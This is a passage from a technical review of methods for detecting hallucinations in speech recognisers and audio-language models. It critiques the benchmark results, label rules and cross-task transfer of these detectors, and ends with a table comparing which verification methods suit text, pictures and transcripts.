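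The detectors were tested on speeches from the European Parliament and scored by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). Random guessing would score about 0.03, the share of transcripts labelled as hallucinated.

| Method | Voxtral-3B | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty over tokens | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| RAUQ, an attention method for text | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Attention Score, another method for text | 0.09 | 0.04 |
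| Audio ratio | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| All four attention measures | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The gain on Voxtral-3B is large, and the text methods did worse without adaptation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting them. The new detectors were trained on 40,000 labelled transcripts, while the other methods in the table are fixed formulas. Training the original Lookback Lens on the same transcripts would show how much of the gain came from the change to audio.

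The detectors were less reliable on CALLHOME, a collection of noisy telephone conversations. The detector that used all four measures on Qwen2-Audio flagged 76% of the clips, although only 21% were labelled as containing hallucinations. It caught nearly all of these, but only 26% of its flags were correct. Perplexity, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, had an F1 of 0.58 on the same clips, compared with 0.41 for the detector.

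Waldendorf and colleagues mainly blame the threshold, which they had set using the parliamentary speeches. They note that the detector's PR-AUC on the calls, 0.61, was about as high as on the speeches. However, guessing would score higher on the calls (about 0.21) than on the speeches because hallucinations are more common in the calls, so similar scores don't mean the detector ranked the clips equally well. Voxtral's detectors did better. One that used only 99 features reached 0.64 on the calls, compared with 0.59 for average uncertainty.

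The labels are another weakness. A transcript counted as hallucinated if

word error rate + SHALLOW's semantic score > 0.7

The method works without a human transcript, but the labels used to test it came from a rule that compares texts. On the sample that people had labelled, 98% of the transcripts the rule selected were hallucinations, but it found only 44% of all the hallucinations. A detector that correctly flagged one the rule had missed would be scored as wrong. Nobody checked the rule on the telephone calls, where it may also be too broad. Some clips have only two words, and if the recogniser mishears both, the word error rate is 100% and the clip counts as a hallucination, however similar the words sound.

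Detectors trained on transcription also failed to detect hallucinations in speech translation, with a PR-AUC of 0.15 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.08 for Voxtral-3B. Training new detectors on translations raised both scores to 0.44. The labels for the two tasks came from different measures, which may explain part of the failure. Still, if detectors can't transfer from one speech task to another, their failure to transfer from text to speech is little evidence that speech is special. The general method carried over, but detectors had to be trained again for each model and task.

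### Audio or transcript?

If speech needs its own verification methods, a detector that uses the recording should do better than one that uses only the transcript. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) can't settle the question, although it seems to test this prediction.

In one study, researchers had language models insert false or misleading details into English, Russian and Kazakh news articles. Synthetic voices read the original and altered articles aloud, and speech recognisers transcribed the recordings. Detectors then had to identify the altered articles without seeing the originals. The "hallucination" here is in the speech itself, so even a perfect transcript contains it, whereas a detail invented by a recogniser appears only in the transcript.

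Aristombayeva and colleagues decline to compare audio with transcripts, even for their own task. Half of the audio items were longer than 96 seconds, and one model, according to its documentation, cuts off audio after 30 seconds. The audio and transcript tests also used different sets of articles. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, was right on 83% of Kazakh recordings and 28% of Kazakh transcripts. The difference in articles can explain this gap, because the model almost always answered "unaltered", which was correct for 85% of the articles in the audio test and 28% in the transcript test.

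On the basic task of spotting an alteration, Gemma-3n was the only one of the five audio-capable models to score higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. It did so on transcripts, and the researchers hadn't kept its answers for audio.

Text detectors trained for the task scored much higher, but partly because they had learned to recognise machine-written prose, which would be useless for checking a speech recogniser. One of them, ReMBERT, flagged 35% of a set of truthful Russian articles written by people, but flagged the whole set after a language model had rewritten it without changing any facts.

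Kudryavtsev and colleagues' experiment is more informative about transcripts because the same model corrected the same drafts with and without the audio. The results suggest that audio helps the model avoid needless corrections, though the experiment tested correction rather than detection.

### Which methods carry over

The table sorts the main methods by whether they work as they are, work once adapted, or don't apply. "As it is" means a tester can use the method without redesigning it, though it may still miss most errors. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

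Some methods for verifying text can be applied to audio only for certain tasks. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, applies semantic entropy to models that answer questions about audio. An answer can use any wording with the right meaning, but a transcript should contain the speaker's own words, so grouping transcripts by meaning could hide real differences in wording.

| Method | Written answers and summaries | Generated pictures | Transcripts |
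|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts | As it is | Once adapted: a model must read the picture first | Does not apply: a true sentence may be one that nobody said |
| Splitting into claims or questions | As it is | Once adapted: questions come from the prompt or the facts it implies | Once adapted: needs a human transcript and can miss added words |
| Testing for entailment | As it is, if there is a source | Once adapted: a vision-language model compares the picture with the prompt | Once adapted: needs a human transcript |
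| Counting wrong words | Does not apply: many wordings are correct | Once adapted: only for writing inside the picture | As it is, with a human transcript |
| Comparing repeated runs | As it is, for errors that vary | Once adapted: only for details that should stay the same | Once adapted: the runs must be able to differ, and stock phrases may still repeat |
| Measuring attention to the input | As it is, if there is a source | – | Once adapted: needs training for each model and task |
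| Aligning words with sound | Does not apply | Does not apply | As it is, but weak on real calls |
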